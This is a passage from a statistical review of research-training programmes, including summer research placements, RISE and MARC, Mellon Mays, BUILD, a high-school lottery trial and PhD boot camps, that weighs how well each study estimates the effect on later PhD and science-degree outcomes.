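| PhD, including joint medical PhDs | 43 of 92 (47%) | 20 of 58 (34%) |
| PhD, women | 29 of 50 (58%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| PhD, everyone else | 14 of 42 (33%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |

The overall difference in PhD entry is about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 either way, so the programme could have had a large effect or none. Coller and colleagues emphasise the result for women, which is much too large to be chance in a simple comparison of the two groups. Participants other than women were 13 points less likely to start a PhD than those who declined, though that difference could easily be chance. It would be odd if, as these results suggest at face value, the same ten weeks made women much more likely to start a PhD and everyone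 else less likely.

Differences in why people said no could produce the same pattern. Someone who declines for a software internship may already be heading away from a PhD, and having many such people among the decliners would make the programme look better than it was. Including people who chose another research programme instead would have the opposite effect. Coller and colleagues acknowledge that men and women may have declined for different reasons, and that some decliners probably had a similar experience elsewhere. Among ethnic minority students, the decliners were also closer to graduation, and some may have declined because they were about to start graduate school. It would have been easy and very useful to ask people why they declined.

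### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Compared participants with | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagan and colleagues | Similar students nationally | Plans for scientific graduate or professional study | 14 to 17 points, or 9 with fuller adjustment |
| Hurtado and colleagues | Similar science graduates nationally | Enrolment within seven years of entering college | 9 points |
| Wilson and colleagues | Applicants not selected | Pursuing a doctorate | 48% more likely |
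| *Undergraduate Summer Research Programs and Graduate School Outcomes* | Rejected applicants | Completing an advanced degree | Rates similar |
| Coller and colleagues | Applicants who declined a place | Starting a PhD | 12 points, could be chance |

Each comparison group differs from the participants in its own way. People who never applied may not have wanted to do research. Rejected applicants wanted to, but were judged less suitable. Those who declined a place were suitable but had something else to do. In the psychology study, the estimated benefit shrank steadily as the comparison group became more like the participants, as one might expect. The five studies together don't show this pattern, probably because they also differ in field, outcome and length of follow-up.

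The groups also differ in how much research they did without the programme. In Hurtado and colleagues' sample, 20% of graduates had been in a structured programme and 48% had done any research. So 28 of every 80 graduates outside the programmes, about a third of the comparison group, had done research with a professor anyway. This may be why structured programmes seemed to add less (9 points) than research with a professor did (14). A student at a large research university who doesn't get a summer place can often ask a professor for research work instead, while a student at a small teaching college may not have that option. An REU place could therefore help the second student much more, even if both would have enjoyed it equally.

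None of these comparisons used a lottery or a strict admissions cut-off. Either seems feasible for popular programmes. UCLA's programme, for example, had 321 applicants in 2020 and had taken 49 students the previous summer. In 2013, Eagan and colleagues recommended small randomised experiments on individual programmes.

### Confirming a plan or creating one

A summer in a laboratory can make a student who already wants a PhD more certain about it, or give the idea to a student who had never considered one. Both might say in a survey that the summer inspired them. The programme has clearly changed the second student's course, but it has an effect on the first only if that student would otherwise have lost interest or failed to get into graduate school, which certainly happens.

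The National Academies conclude that research experience often confirms or clarifies goals that students already had. In one study they reviewed, students' expectations of what research would do for their careers were high at the start and unchanged at the end. Hurtado and colleagues cite work suggesting that early experiences are more likely to spark an interest in science, while later ones sustain it. If so, programmes that mainly admit students in the last two years of their degrees, as UCLA's does, may reach them too late to create many new researchers.

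Still, some students do discover research this way. Hurtado and colleagues describe a study of alumni who had done undergraduate research. Of the 24 who had decided on a biomedical PhD, 11 had not considered a research career when they entered college. The study had no comparison group of similar students who did no research, so we don't know how many of the 11 would have come to research by another route.

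Programmes can easily raise their success rates by admitting people whose plans are already firm. *Proxies for Success* (Whittington, Wallace and Shadding, 2017) studied 88 people who took part in an eight-week summer programme or a one-year programme for recent graduates at Washington University in St. Louis. The share who went on to PhDs more than doubled between the first funding period (2007 to 2011) and the second (2012 to 2015). The organisers had been adding questions to the application, reference form and interview about how committed each applicant was to a PhD, and the success rate rose along with the number of questions. Participants' grades and type of college did not explain the rise.

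Whittington and colleagues present this as a way for programmes to improve their outcomes, but it may only have improved their selection of students. A student who can convince an interviewer that she is set on a PhD will probably start one wherever she spends the summer, so the programme has less to add. Longer programmes have the same problem. According to *Broadening participation*, students admitted to two of them, RISE and MARC, were probably already on a path to success.

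Counting PhDs as the measure of success also means counting every student who gives up on research as a failure, even though some of them have made a good decision. A student who finds laboratory work dull or lonely loses less time by learning this in a ten-week program than in the third year of a doctorate. In the national survey of 2003 and 2005, 8% of participants said that their interest in a scientific career had fallen. In interviews described by the National Academies, students said that internships and other professional work had helped them choose a direction, but only research experience had helped them decide whether a research career or a PhD was right for them.

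Suppose that before the summer, 60 of 100 students plan to do a PhD. Ten of the 60 discover they dislike research, and ten of the other 40 discover they like it. Sixty students still go on to PhDs, so a perfect trial that counted only PhD entrants would find no effect, even though 20 people had changed their plans for good reasons. Some sorting of this kind could have occurred in the psychology study despite the similar rates, though nothing in its results suggests it did.

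A student who spends the summer on a tedious project with an absent mentor may wrongly conclude that all research is like that and leave. To test whether programs lead to better decisions, evaluators could check whether participants who start a PhD are less likely to abandon it than similar PhD students who did not take part. They could also ask participants who left research, a few years later, whether they regret it.

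## Longer undergraduate programmes with conflicting results

Some American universities keep undergraduates in research training for one to four years instead of a single summer. Students work with a professor during term as well as in the holidays, and they usually get money, conference trips and help applying for a PhD. The funders mostly wanted to bring more Black, Hispanic and Native American students into research. Evaluators have followed some of these students for 20 years, so they can count finished PhDs, which was rarely possible for the ten-week programmes. But the results of two large evaluations seem to conflict. One found that participants in the RISE and MARC programmes earned PhDs at about twice the rate of similar students, while the other found no sign that the Mellon Mays fellowship had produced any extra PhDs.

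### RISE and MARC after 20 years

The Research Initiative for Scientific Enhancement (RISE) and Minority Access to Research Careers (MARC) were NIH programmes for undergraduates heading for biomedical research. NIH funded universities to run their own versions, nearly all of which combined research with mentoring by a professor. MARC took honours students in their last two years of college. RISE was less selective and operated at universities with many minority students. A typical RISE grant in 2005 was about $600,000 a year for about 25 undergraduates and five master's students, or $20,000 per student.

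*Broadening participation*, which Anna Woodcock and colleagues published in June 2026, followed 743 students from 2005 to 2025. Of these, 397 were in RISE or MARC and 346 were comparison students, some at universities with neither programme. The researchers checked degrees against national records and established the outcome for 96% of eligible students, which is exceptionally good after 20 years.

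| | RISE | RISE comparison | MARC | MARC comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 329 | 279 | 68 | 67 |
| Earned a PhD | 20% | 10% | 34% | 15% |
| Average grade at the start (out of 4) | 3.32 | 3.25 | 3.57 | 3.39 |
| Intention to pursue a research career (0 to 10) | 8.65 | 8.33 | 9.27 | 8.60 |

The difference is 10 percentage points for RISE (margin of error about ±6) and 19 points for MARC (about ±14).

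After adjusting for grades and intentions, Woodcock and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.06 for the two programmes together. They mistakenly say this reflects "an approximately 67% likelihood of completion". The 67% appears to come from dividing 2.06 by 3.06, which would convert odds into a probability, but 2.06 is a ratio between two odds. Only about 22% of participants earned a PhD, compared with about 11% of the comparison students. Starting from 11%, an odds ratio of 2.06 would raise the rate to about 20%, a gain of 9 points, making participants about 1.8 times as likely to finish a PhD.

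### How similar the comparison students were

Although Woodcock and colleagues matched students on traits including grades and career intentions, participants in both programmes started with higher grades and firmer intentions than their comparison groups. The researchers point out that these gaps were not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance because small groups can differ a good deal without the difference being significant. A better check is to divide each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely students vary. In *BUILDing pathways to health-related research careers in biomedical and behavioral sciences*, an evaluation of a similar programme, Arruda, Vu and colleagues (2025) accepted gaps of up to 0.1 standard deviations. The gaps here are about 0.18 for RISE and 0.5 for MARC, on both grades and intentions.

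Adjusting for these gaps lowered the estimate only from about 11 points to 9, so they probably don't explain most of the result. Differences the survey missed are more worrying. It measured intention with a single question, and the average answer was 8.6 out of 10, which left little room to separate the most committed students from the rest.

The researchers also first surveyed participants after they had joined RISE or MARC, and most of the sample were in their third or fourth year. Students who had already quit a programme were not counted as participants, which makes the programmes look better. But the training may already have raised participants' grades and ambitions, in which case adjusting for those factors removes part of the true effect.

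The choice of comparison group also affects the result. Woodcock and colleagues removed 131 comparison students who had other funding, more than a quarter of the group, so that they could compare being in RISE or MARC with having no such support. That is a reasonable question, but students who miss out on RISE can often find another scholarship or research programme, and a funder needs to know what RISE adds beyond those alternatives. The removed students were probably also stronger than average, since someone had chosen to fund them. If they earned PhDs at the same rate as the participants, 22%, including them would raise the comparison group's rate from 11% to 14% and cut the unadjusted gap from 11 points to about 8.

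RISE and MARC therefore probably produced some extra PhDs, though likely fewer than 9 per 100 students if those students could otherwise have joined other programmes. If each student stayed two years at $20,000 a year, an extra PhD would have cost about $440,000 in 2005 prices at 9 per 100 students, or $800,000 at 5 per 100.

### Mellon Mays

The Mellon Foundation started its undergraduate fellowship in 1988 to bring more minority students into university teaching and research, mainly in the humanities but also in some sciences. Colleges usually choose fellows late in their second year. Each fellow has a mentor, attends seminars and receives a stipend during term and over the summer. The foundation also repays up to $10,000 of student loans for fellows who finish a PhD in an approved field.

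By 2014 the Mellon Mays programme had taken more than 4,000 students, of whom 506 had earned PhDs and another 665 were working on one. Prenovitz, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *An Evaluation of The Mellon Mays Undergraduate Fellowship's Effect on PhD Production*, estimate that about a quarter of fellows will eventually finish a PhD. Among all underrepresented minority students who graduated from the same colleges in years when the colleges were not taking part, the rate was about 4%. But colleges choose fellows for their academic promise and interest in an academic career. In a 2007 survey, 67% of current and former fellows said they would or might have aspired to a PhD without the programme.

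Prenovitz and colleagues compared whole colleges before and after they joined the programme, so they didn't have to find similar students to compare with the fellows. They counted PhDs among all the minority graduates of 32 colleges, whether or not they had been fellows. The colleges chose their first fellows at various times between 1989 and 2001, so those that had not yet joined served as the comparison. The PhD records stopped in 2011, which gave 2002 graduates only nine years to finish a PhD, so the researchers also estimated how many later graduates would eventually finish.

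None of these approaches showed a detectable effect. According to the paper, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, excludes a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points. This figure is doubtful because the paper's results table does not support it for arts and sciences, which include all the fellowship's fields. The estimate for arts and sciences is a rise of 1.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 either way, so a rise of almost 5 points is also compatible with the data. Giving more weight to colleges with more minority graduates lowers the upper limit to 0.8 points. Only the estimates for all subjects combined give a limit of around 0.4.

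### Whether the two results conflict

A null result for a whole college sounds like a null result for its fellows, but the foundation normally pays for only about five fellows a year at each college. Suppose the fellowship doubles their chance of finishing a PhD, from 12.5% to 25%. That would be a slightly larger effect than the one for RISE. The college's overall rate would rise by 12.5 points multiplied by the fellows' share of eligible graduates:

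| Minority graduates per year | Five fellows as a share | Rise in the college's PhD rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 1.25 points |
| 140 | 3.6% | 0.45 points |
| 214 (average in 1985) | 2.3% | 0.29 points |
| 333 (average in 2005) | 1.5% | 0.19 points |

So at a college of average size, the fellowship could double its fellows' PhD rate and still raise the college's rate by less than 0.4 points. In a college with 214 eligible graduates, a 0.4-point limit rules out only effects on fellows of more than 17 points. With 333 graduates, it rules out only effects above 27 points. If only a quarter of fellows finish PhDs, the effect can't exceed 25 points, so at that size the study could not show whether the fellowship was responsible for all of its fellows' PhDs or none of them.

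The colleges vary a lot in size, and a few large ones pull up the averages. An effect should be easier to see at a small college, where five fellows might be a tenth of the eligible graduates. But with only 50 graduates, one extra PhD moves the rate by 2 points, so the results also vary more. When Prenovitz and colleagues split the colleges by size and looked at the share of students who were fellows, the estimates were negative for small colleges and positive for medium and large ones, but none was statistically significant.

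Other changes also seem to have affected the colleges' PhD rates. When the researchers compared each Mellon college with its closest match outside the programme, they estimated that joining lowered the PhD rate for all subjects by 1.8 percentage points. In a college with 214 eligible graduates, that is nearly four fewer PhDs a year. The fellowship is very unlikely to have caused this, because it would have had to deter four of the five fellows from finishing PhDs they would otherwise have completed. Some of the matches were poor, including a Bible college and a music conservatory, which are very different from places like Harvard and Yale. If unrelated differences can shift the estimate by almost 2 points, the method can't reliably detect an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

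Another of the paper's results is harder to reconcile with RISE. Prenovitz and colleagues used year-to-year changes in colleges' numbers of fellows to conclude that each added fellow led to only 0.01 to 0.02 extra PhDs, equivalent to raising that fellow's chance of earning a PhD by 1 or 2 percentage points. They think even this is probably too high, because colleges could save places for years with strong applicants.

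However, some of these estimates come from a negative binomial model, a method for analysing counts. Its coefficients normally measure proportional changes, so 0.017 would mean 1.7% more PhDs per fellow. If 4% of 214 graduates finish a PhD, the college produces about nine a year, and 1.7% of nine is about 0.15 of a PhD, which is more than the RISE effect. The paper also gives estimates from ordinary linear regression, which should be in numbers of PhDs rather than percentages, and these are about 0.02. Their margin of error, about 0.03, looks much too narrow, because a total of nine PhDs would vary far more than that by chance from year to year. This part of the study therefore deserves little weight until someone checks the units.

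So the two evaluations are compatible, although the programmes may differ in how well they work. Many Mellon colleges joined partly because their graduates already went on to PhDs at high rates, and RISE students may have had fewer other routes into research. Prenovitz and colleagues advise programmes that want more PhDs to select people who might or might not do one without the programme. The most obviously promising students may still benefit in other ways, for example by getting into a better doctoral programme.

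### Research within the Meyerhoff programme

The Meyerhoff Scholars Program at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, is longer and more intensive than RISE or Mellon Mays. It begins with a six-week summer course before the first term and continues throughout the degree, with scholarships, study groups, close advising and research placements. *Outcomes and Processes in the Meyerhoff Scholars Program* (2016) compared 479 African-American students who entered between 1989 and 2004 with 249 who were offered a place but went to another university. Of those who entered, 28.6% had earned a STEM PhD, compared with 6.0% of those who declined.

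A gap of 23 points is far too large to be chance. Ability doesn't explain it either, because the decliners had similar school grades and mathematics scores and slightly higher verbal scores. But the two groups may have wanted different things. The programme openly aims to produce research scientists, so a student who preferred medicine had good reason to decline, and an ordinary medical degree did not count as a success. The paper also describes Meyerhoff students as 7.5 times more likely to earn a PhD after adjustment, but this is another odds ratio misread as a ratio of probabilities. The ratio of the two groups' PhD rates is 4.8.

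The programme has so many components that it is hard to know which ones mattered. To estimate the contribution of research, *The STEM Pipeline* (Pender, Marcotte and colleagues, 2010) compares 375 Meyerhoff students who had done at least one summer research placement with 77 who had done none. After adjustment for test scores, intended subject and family background, those with a placement were about 25 percentage points more likely to start a science PhD. Research on campus during the academic year was associated with a separate increase of 12 to 16 points.

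The association grew with the number of summers. Compared with students who had done none, the difference was 22 points for one summer, 32 for two, 40 for three and 62 for four, although only about ten students had done four. Extra summers may have had an additional effect, but keener students would also have signed up for more of them. The timing of the placements supports the second explanation. A placement after the final year had the largest association, 23 points, compared with 13 for the second or third summer and nothing clear for the first. Most students going straight on to a PhD would already have applied by the end of their final year, so their research that summer was more likely a result of the decision than a cause of it.

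Pender and colleagues tried to get round this with instrumental variables, which are factors that change a student's chance of a placement but affect PhD entry in no other way. They used unemployment rates and the university's research funding. The estimated effect was close to zero, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive because these factors predicted placements poorly. Unemployment is also a questionable choice, since people may go to graduate school because jobs are scarce.

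A much larger study has the same weakness. In *Undergraduate Research Experience and Post-graduate Achievement Among Students from Underrepresented Groups*, Barker, Messier and colleagues (2023) analysed 10,143 students in a support programme that covers all 23 campuses of California State University. Some students did research with a professor, while others took part only in activities such as advising. Those who did research were much more likely to earn a postgraduate degree in science or engineering, including master's degrees, and students with two or more years of research did slightly better than those with one. Comparing students within the same programme removes differences in who joined it, but not in who chose to do research. The weighting used to make the groups comparable included grades, subject and campus, but no measure of whether a student already wanted a postgraduate degree.

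### BUILD

NIH later paid for a larger programme called Building Infrastructure Leading to Diversity (BUILD). At one university it trained about 130 students a year, compared with 10 in MARC and 20 to 25 in RISE, according to *A comparison of applicant and accepted student characteristics to research training programs*. In the main version at California State University, Long Beach, students first work on a professor's research project for at least 30 hours a week during an eight-week summer. They continue the research for two academic years, and must apply to spend the second summer at a more research-intensive university.

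Arruda and colleagues compared 268 BUILD students at Long Beach with 227 matched students, up to six years after graduation. By then, 26.5% of the BUILD students had enrolled in a PhD, compared with 7.5% of the matched students. Eighteen BUILD students and two matched students had finished a PhD, but six years is too soon to count completions. The 19-point enrolment gap is much larger than the RISE effect.

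One likely reason is that BUILD chose students who wanted PhDs. Its selectors screened out applicants who were interested only in professional degrees such as medicine, and the matching did not account for students' intentions. BUILD students were half as likely as the comparison students to enter a professional doctorate (5.6% against 11.1%), which fits this explanation. If we count every kind of doctoral programme, the gap shrinks from 19 points to about 14. The programme may have persuaded some students to choose research over professions such as pharmacy, but screening out applicants who were set on those professions could have produced the same pattern.

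The matching did include whether students had enrolled in independent research, which had been by far the largest difference between BUILD students and everyone else. The estimate is therefore closer to the effect of BUILD compared with doing research outside the programme. Woodcock and colleagues instead matched on intentions but removed comparison students who had other funding. A study that matched on intentions and kept students with other support would probably report a smaller effect than either of these studies.

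### One year or two

Long Beach later ran a one-year version of BUILD alongside the two-year one, with the same kind of mentoring, pay and weekly meetings. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program...* (Vu, Arruda and colleagues, 2026) compared 64 one-year students with 53 two-year students who joined between 2019 and 2023.

| | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Published at least one paper | 9.7% | 26.1% |
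| Enrolled in a doctoral programme | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Enrolled in a master's programme | 37.5% | 34.0% |

The two-year students also gave more talks at professional conferences and rated their research skills more highly. The two groups were about equally likely to think of themselves as scientists and to feel that they belonged in their profession. The difference in publications is unsurprising, because Vu and colleagues counted papers from the third and fourth years of college. The one-year students were in the programme for only the fourth year, and a paper often takes more than a year from first experiment to print.

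The enrolment result is uncertain because the groups were small. The margin of error on the difference in doctoral enrolment is about 17 points either way, so the longer programme could have been anywhere from 7 points better to 26 points worse. One-year students also graduated a year earlier than two-year students who joined at the same time, which gave them longer to enrol. Long Beach had chosen the one-year students partly because they had already done some research, so for many of them the comparison was between two years in BUILD and one year in BUILD after earlier research elsewhere. The study therefore offers little support for giving complete beginners only one year.

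Students who stayed longer published more but were no more likely to continue in research, a pattern similar to that among the NIH physicians who stayed for a third year. In both cases, the people who stayed longer already differed from the others. But a second year could plausibly help students finish a paper without changing whether they want to be researchers. If it costs about as much as the first, the same money could give someone else a first year. A university could test the effect of a second year fairly cheaply by admitting everyone for one year and then holding a lottery for the second among those who want to stay.

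## Programmes lasting a few weeks: a randomised trial and a null result

An elite technical university in the north-eastern United States used a lottery to fill places on its summer programmes for high-school students about to start their final year. One of the programmes lasted only a week. In *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2026) tracked the applicants for six years after they left school and found that the programmes changed where many of them went to college. Another team studied short boot camps for new PhD students, which seem more likely to produce researchers, and found no benefit.

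### Three ways to spend a summer

The university wanted to bring more Black, Hispanic and Native American students into science and engineering. It ran three programmes between 2014 and 2016, all free apart from travel.

In the six-week programme, about 80 students a year lived on campus. They took courses in mathematics, physics, life sciences and humanities, plus an elective such as genomics or digital design, and toured laboratories and technology companies. The one-week programme offered a single engineering project course and a shortened version of the rest. The six-month online programme included videos, discussion groups, engineering assignments and five days on campus. All three gave advice on applying to college, from personal counselling in the six-week programme to a question forum in the online one, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *'From STEM to earn'* (2026).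 The programmes consisted of taught courses rather than research placements, so they are only loosely comparable to a research fellowship.

Each year the university cut more than 2,000 applicants to about 700 before holding the lottery. The 2,084 students in the trial had an average grade of 3.86 out of 4, and their mathematics scores were two standard deviations above the national average. The programmes might do much less for ordinary students.

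### How the lottery worked

The university wanted all its top-ranked applicants to get a place on something. In general, it drew lots among the top group to decide which of the three programmes to offer them, and among the next group to decide between the online programme and nothing. Chance alone therefore supports two comparisons: the residential programmes against the online one, and the online one against no offer. Nobody in the top group went without an offer, so comparing the residential programmes with no offer takes an extra step. For the six-week programme's effect on science and engineering degrees, the sum is:

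8.8 points (six weeks minus online, top group) + 3.0 points (online minus no offer, next group) = 11.8 points

This is right only if the online programme would have helped both groups equally. In an earlier version of the same paper, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2024) checked whether higher-rated students gained more within each group. They found no consistent pattern, though higher-rated students in the online programme were more likely to graduate from an elite college.

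The table gives their main estimates, which all come from one model with a similar assumption. Effects are in percentage points. "Elite" colleges are those in the most competitive category of a standard American college guide. The Ford School's announcement of the 2026 paper gives the same main results.

| Outcome | No offer | Six weeks | One week | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started at any four-year college | 87.9% | +2.9 | +3.6 | +1.3 |
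| Started at an elite college | 47.7% | +16.6 | +13.4 | +9.2 |
| Started at the host university | 5.7% | +16.7 | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| Degree within six years | 77.4% | +2.5 | +8.8 | +4.0 |
| Degree from an elite college | 43.0% | +11.5 | +14.8 | +9.4 |
| Science or engineering degree | 52.0% | +11.5 | +11.5 | +2.8 |

The firmest result is that offering students a place on the online programme raised the share who started at elite colleges by 9.2 percentage points, give or take about 7. This estimate relies only on the lottery being random. Since 77% of those offered an online place accepted it, the effect on those who took part was about 12 points (9.2 / 0.77). The researchers took enrolment and degrees from national and university records, so the result does not depend on applicants who lost the lottery answering a survey years later.

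The effects on science degrees are less certain, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for the six-week programme and 11 for the one-week programme. In *Residential versus Online?*, Cohodes, Ho and colleagues (2024) combined the two residential programmes and compared them only with the online one, so the comparison again relies on random assignment alone. Residential students were 9 points more likely to earn a science degree, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

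The trial is also better evidence on length than the comparisons of longer and shorter stays at NIH and Long Beach, because a lottery decided whether top-ranked students got six weeks or one. Six weeks produced no more science degrees than one, although the margins of error are wide enough that the trial could have missed a sizeable difference. The six-week programme cost about $15,000 per student and the one-week about $2,000. Allowing for students who declined, an extra science degree cost roughly $113,000 with the long programme and $15,000 with the short one. The short programme used staff and facilities already paid for through the long one, so it would probably have cost more on its own.

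### Applying to different colleges

Cohodes and colleagues think the programmes worked mainly by changing where students applied. Of the students without an offer, 32% applied to the host university, compared with 78% of those offered the six-week programme. The other two programmes also more than doubled the application rate. In a survey, students with offers were more likely to have applied to other elite colleges too, though the differences were smaller.

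The host university also accepted a larger share of applicants from its residential programmes. It admitted about 19% of applicants from the no-offer group, 22% from the online programme, 38% from the one-week programme and 47% from the six-week programme. Admissions officers may have favoured students from the university's own programmes, or those students may have been better prepared. To separate these explanations, Cohodes and colleagues compared the programme students with students in the no-offer group who had attended another science summer programme. Six-week students who applied to the host were still about 10 percentage points more likely to get in. One-week and online students had almost no advantage.

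Attending a different college could explain much of the rise in graduation. Students offered the online programme went to colleges whose usual graduation rates predicted a rise of about 4 percentage points, which almost exactly matches the actual rise. This is only a rough check, since elite colleges have high graduation rates partly because they admit strong students.

The explanation works less well for science degrees. Six-week students attended colleges that award a larger share of their degrees in science, which would predict a rise of about 7 points, but the actual rise was about 11. For the one-week programme, the predicted rise was 1 point and the actual rise was about 10. Either the one-week programme also increased science degrees in some other way, or its estimate is too high by chance.

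The programmes do not seem to have made students keener on science. At the end of the summer, 93% of students with an offer planned to major in it, the same share as among those without one. The programmes barely improved students' answers to a calculus question and did not noticeably raise their confidence. Students did report better study skills, but only 65% of the no-offer group answered that survey, compared with 85 to 90% of the others. So the summer helped most students carry out a plan they already had.

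The extra degrees don't show that the programmes produced researchers. Most were in engineering, and many engineers never do research. Cohodes and colleagues stopped following students six years after high school, too early to count doctorates. They estimated that the programmes would raise earnings by 3 to 15%, but they based this on the earnings of earlier graduates of the same colleges and subjects, not on participants' own pay. An extra participant who got into the host university may also have displaced another applicant who would have become an engineer.

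### Boot camps for new PhD students

Many American PhD programmes in the life sciences put new students through a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a bridge programme of four to eight weeks. In late 2016, NIH and the National Science Foundation were supporting this training with about $28 million in active grants. Most earlier evaluations had only asked participants whether they liked the training and found it valuable.

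*Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) instead followed 294 students at 53 universities for the first two years of their doctorates. Of these, 48 attended a boot camp or bridge programme in the summer before or after their first year, and 246 did not. The researchers did not assign anyone to a programme, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

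To measure skill, the researchers collected a research report or proposal that each student had written alone before the PhD, and another at the end of each year. Two biologists with doctorates scored every piece without knowing who wrote it. They gave up to three points for each of 13 skills, such as framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls and drawing conclusions from data. This is a much better test than asking students how much they have learned. The researchers also asked students how confident they were in their abilities.

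Feldon and colleagues measured output by counting journal articles, conference papers and published abstracts, and they checked the references that students supplied. They measured belonging with questionnaires that asked, for example, whether students felt part of their laboratory, whether professors treated them as colleagues, and how important finishing the PhD was to them.

The researchers made 115 comparisons between the two groups, covering both years and the changes between them. Two differences were statistically significant when they adjusted only for gender, and four were when they also adjusted for ethnic minority status, international status and earlier research experience. All of these favoured the students who had not attended. They don't suggest that boot camps do harm, because 115 tests should produce about six significant results by chance, and none remained significant after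 a correction for the number of tests. There was no sign of a benefit even in data analysis, programming, experimental design and writing, the skills the programmes most often taught.

### What the study could have missed

With 48 participants and 246 non-participants, the smallest effect that a single comparison would detect four times in five is about:

2.8 × √(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

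An effect of that size would lift an average student above about two-thirds of similar students who had not attended. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would be well worth a week's training, but the study would have missed it more than half the time. The correction for multiple tests makes detection harder still. If a boot camp improved only one of the 115 outcomes, the effect would need to be about 0.7 standard deviations to have a four-in-five chance of remaining statistically significant after the correction. These figures are rough because adjusting for students' earlier writing would make the comparison more sensitive, while missing data would make it less so.

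The results are more convincing as evidence against a broad benefit. If boot camps had raised most outcomes by 0.3 standard deviations, dozens of the comparisons should have come out in the participants' favour before the correction, and none did. The outcomes overlap a good deal, so they are not 115 separate pieces of evidence, but a large general improvement would have been hard to miss.

The study also had two problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. Students who attended a programme after their first year had answered the first-year surveys before it began, so those answers could not reflect its effect. The analysis excluded 23 students who left the study because they had dropped out of their PhDs, so it would have missed any effect the boot camps had on keeping students from quitting, which is the outcome that matters most for persistence.

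Feldon and colleagues suggest that people mistake an intense experience for an effective one. They cite an experiment in which students learned the same statistics material better over six months than over eight weeks. Other research has found that learners tend to believe they learn better when material is compressed, which might explain why participants praise boot camps. Feldon and colleagues also note that professors who taught short courses liked them partly because they took less time to teach.

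### The Carpentries' reply

The Carpentries is a volunteer organisation that teaches researchers to program and manage data, often in two-day workshops. Its reply, Karen Word's *When Do Workshops Work?*, accepts that spreading lessons out is better where possible, but adds that a university may have too few instructors for a full course, and a working researcher may need a skill before next term.

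Her main objection is that Feldon and colleagues combined programmes with different aims. If one boot camp teaches statistics and another helps students make friends, averaging their results could hide the success of both. The data partly support this objection. Of the 48 participants, 26 had training in data analysis. If it raised their skill by 0.4 standard deviations and the other 22 gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.22, which the study would have had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting.

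Word also argues that PhD students soon take courses covering the same material, which would hide what they had learned in a boot camp. But if everyone reaches the same level within a year, the boot camp has only brought the learning forward, which would not make it a good use of money. The argument is stronger for the Carpentries' own workshops, because many researchers who attend them would never take a full course in programming.

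Word cites a survey of 530 past participants as evidence that these workshops succeed. In it, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they had learned, and 54% said their analyses had become easier to reproduce. She argues that self-reports are a reasonable way to measure confidence and working habits. But the survey had no comparison group, and researchers who already need to program more will probably do so with or without a workshop.

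Later studies of focused training mostly have the same weakness. *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp* reports that 96% of respondents were satisfied with a course on writing grant proposals, and 96% thought their proposals had improved at least moderately. About a quarter of participants did not respond, and those who did were rating their own proposals, which funders might judge differently.

Hartman, Payton and colleagues (2025), in *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities*, tested online lessons lasting up to an hour, chosen to suit each researcher's needs. In the larger of two groups, participants rated their ability 0.62 points higher afterwards on a four-point scale, a big improvement. But the analysis covered only 239 of the 422 people who had enrolled, and people who felt they were learning little may have been the most likely to drop out. The study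 again had no comparison group. Finishing more lessons was significantly linked to greater improvement in a simple analysis, but not in the main one. If the lessons caused the whole improvement, that link should have been stronger.

Surgical training provides somewhat better support for Word. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short courses for new ear, nose and throat surgeons, concludes that they improve knowledge and skills for up to six months, but that any lasting effects are uncertain. That may be enough for a trainee who is about to treat emergencies, but a skill that fades within six months is worth much less to someone starting a research career.

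Four of the people who had worked on the Carpentries' reply later took a more cautious view. With 25 co-authors, they wrote in *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, 2023) that short training may be much less effective than people realise. This is a change of opinion more than new evidence, because they relied heavily on the study by Feldon and colleagues. They also describe that study as covering the training of 294 students, when only 48 had received any. Word is probably right that a short course can teach a specific skill, but nobody has yet shown in a controlled study that such a course makes someone a better researcher years later.

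### Changing what people do next

Short programmes may have lasting effects mainly when they change what participants do next, which would fit both studies. The high-school students had not yet applied to college. A summer at an elite university led many of them to apply to and attend such universities, where they had years of good teaching. The PhD students already had university places and stayed in them, so a week or two of extra classes made little difference to their years of education.

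Neither study tested this. Only one was a randomised trial, and they also differed in the participants' age, the training and the outcomes. Feldon and colleagues did not record whether boot camps changed which supervisor a student chose or which job they later took, so the study could have missed those effects.

Feldon and colleagues also cite an evaluation of eight bridge programmes in Texas for students about to start college. Participants were slightly more likely to pass mathematics and writing courses in their first term, but the advantage had disappeared after two years, and they were no more likely to stay in college. In the Ford School of Public Policy's announcement about her own trial, Cohodes draws a similar lesson: "When we intervene matters." She and her co-authors note that a bridge programme comes too late for students who could have succeeded at a university but never applied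 to it.

The results from undergraduate research programmes don't fit the hypothesis easily. Many of these programmes take students shortly before they apply to graduate school and help with their applications, yet in the psychology study, students accepted to the programme and those rejected completed advanced degrees at similar rates. Perhaps those students already knew which graduate schools they wanted, so a summer could change less. The one-week high-school programme is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because differences between colleges explain so few of the extra science degrees it produced.

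A programme could test the idea by randomly offering some applicants only the training, some only help with choosing and applying for their next position, and some both. If the idea is right, the application help alone should produce most of the lasting effect, and people who already have their next position should gain little from it. Even without random assignment, the organisers of short courses, including ARENA in AI safety, could ask participants before the course where they plan to apply and record where they apply afterwards. They would need the same information from applicants they narrowly rejected, since plans also change without a course.

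## How much the mentor matters

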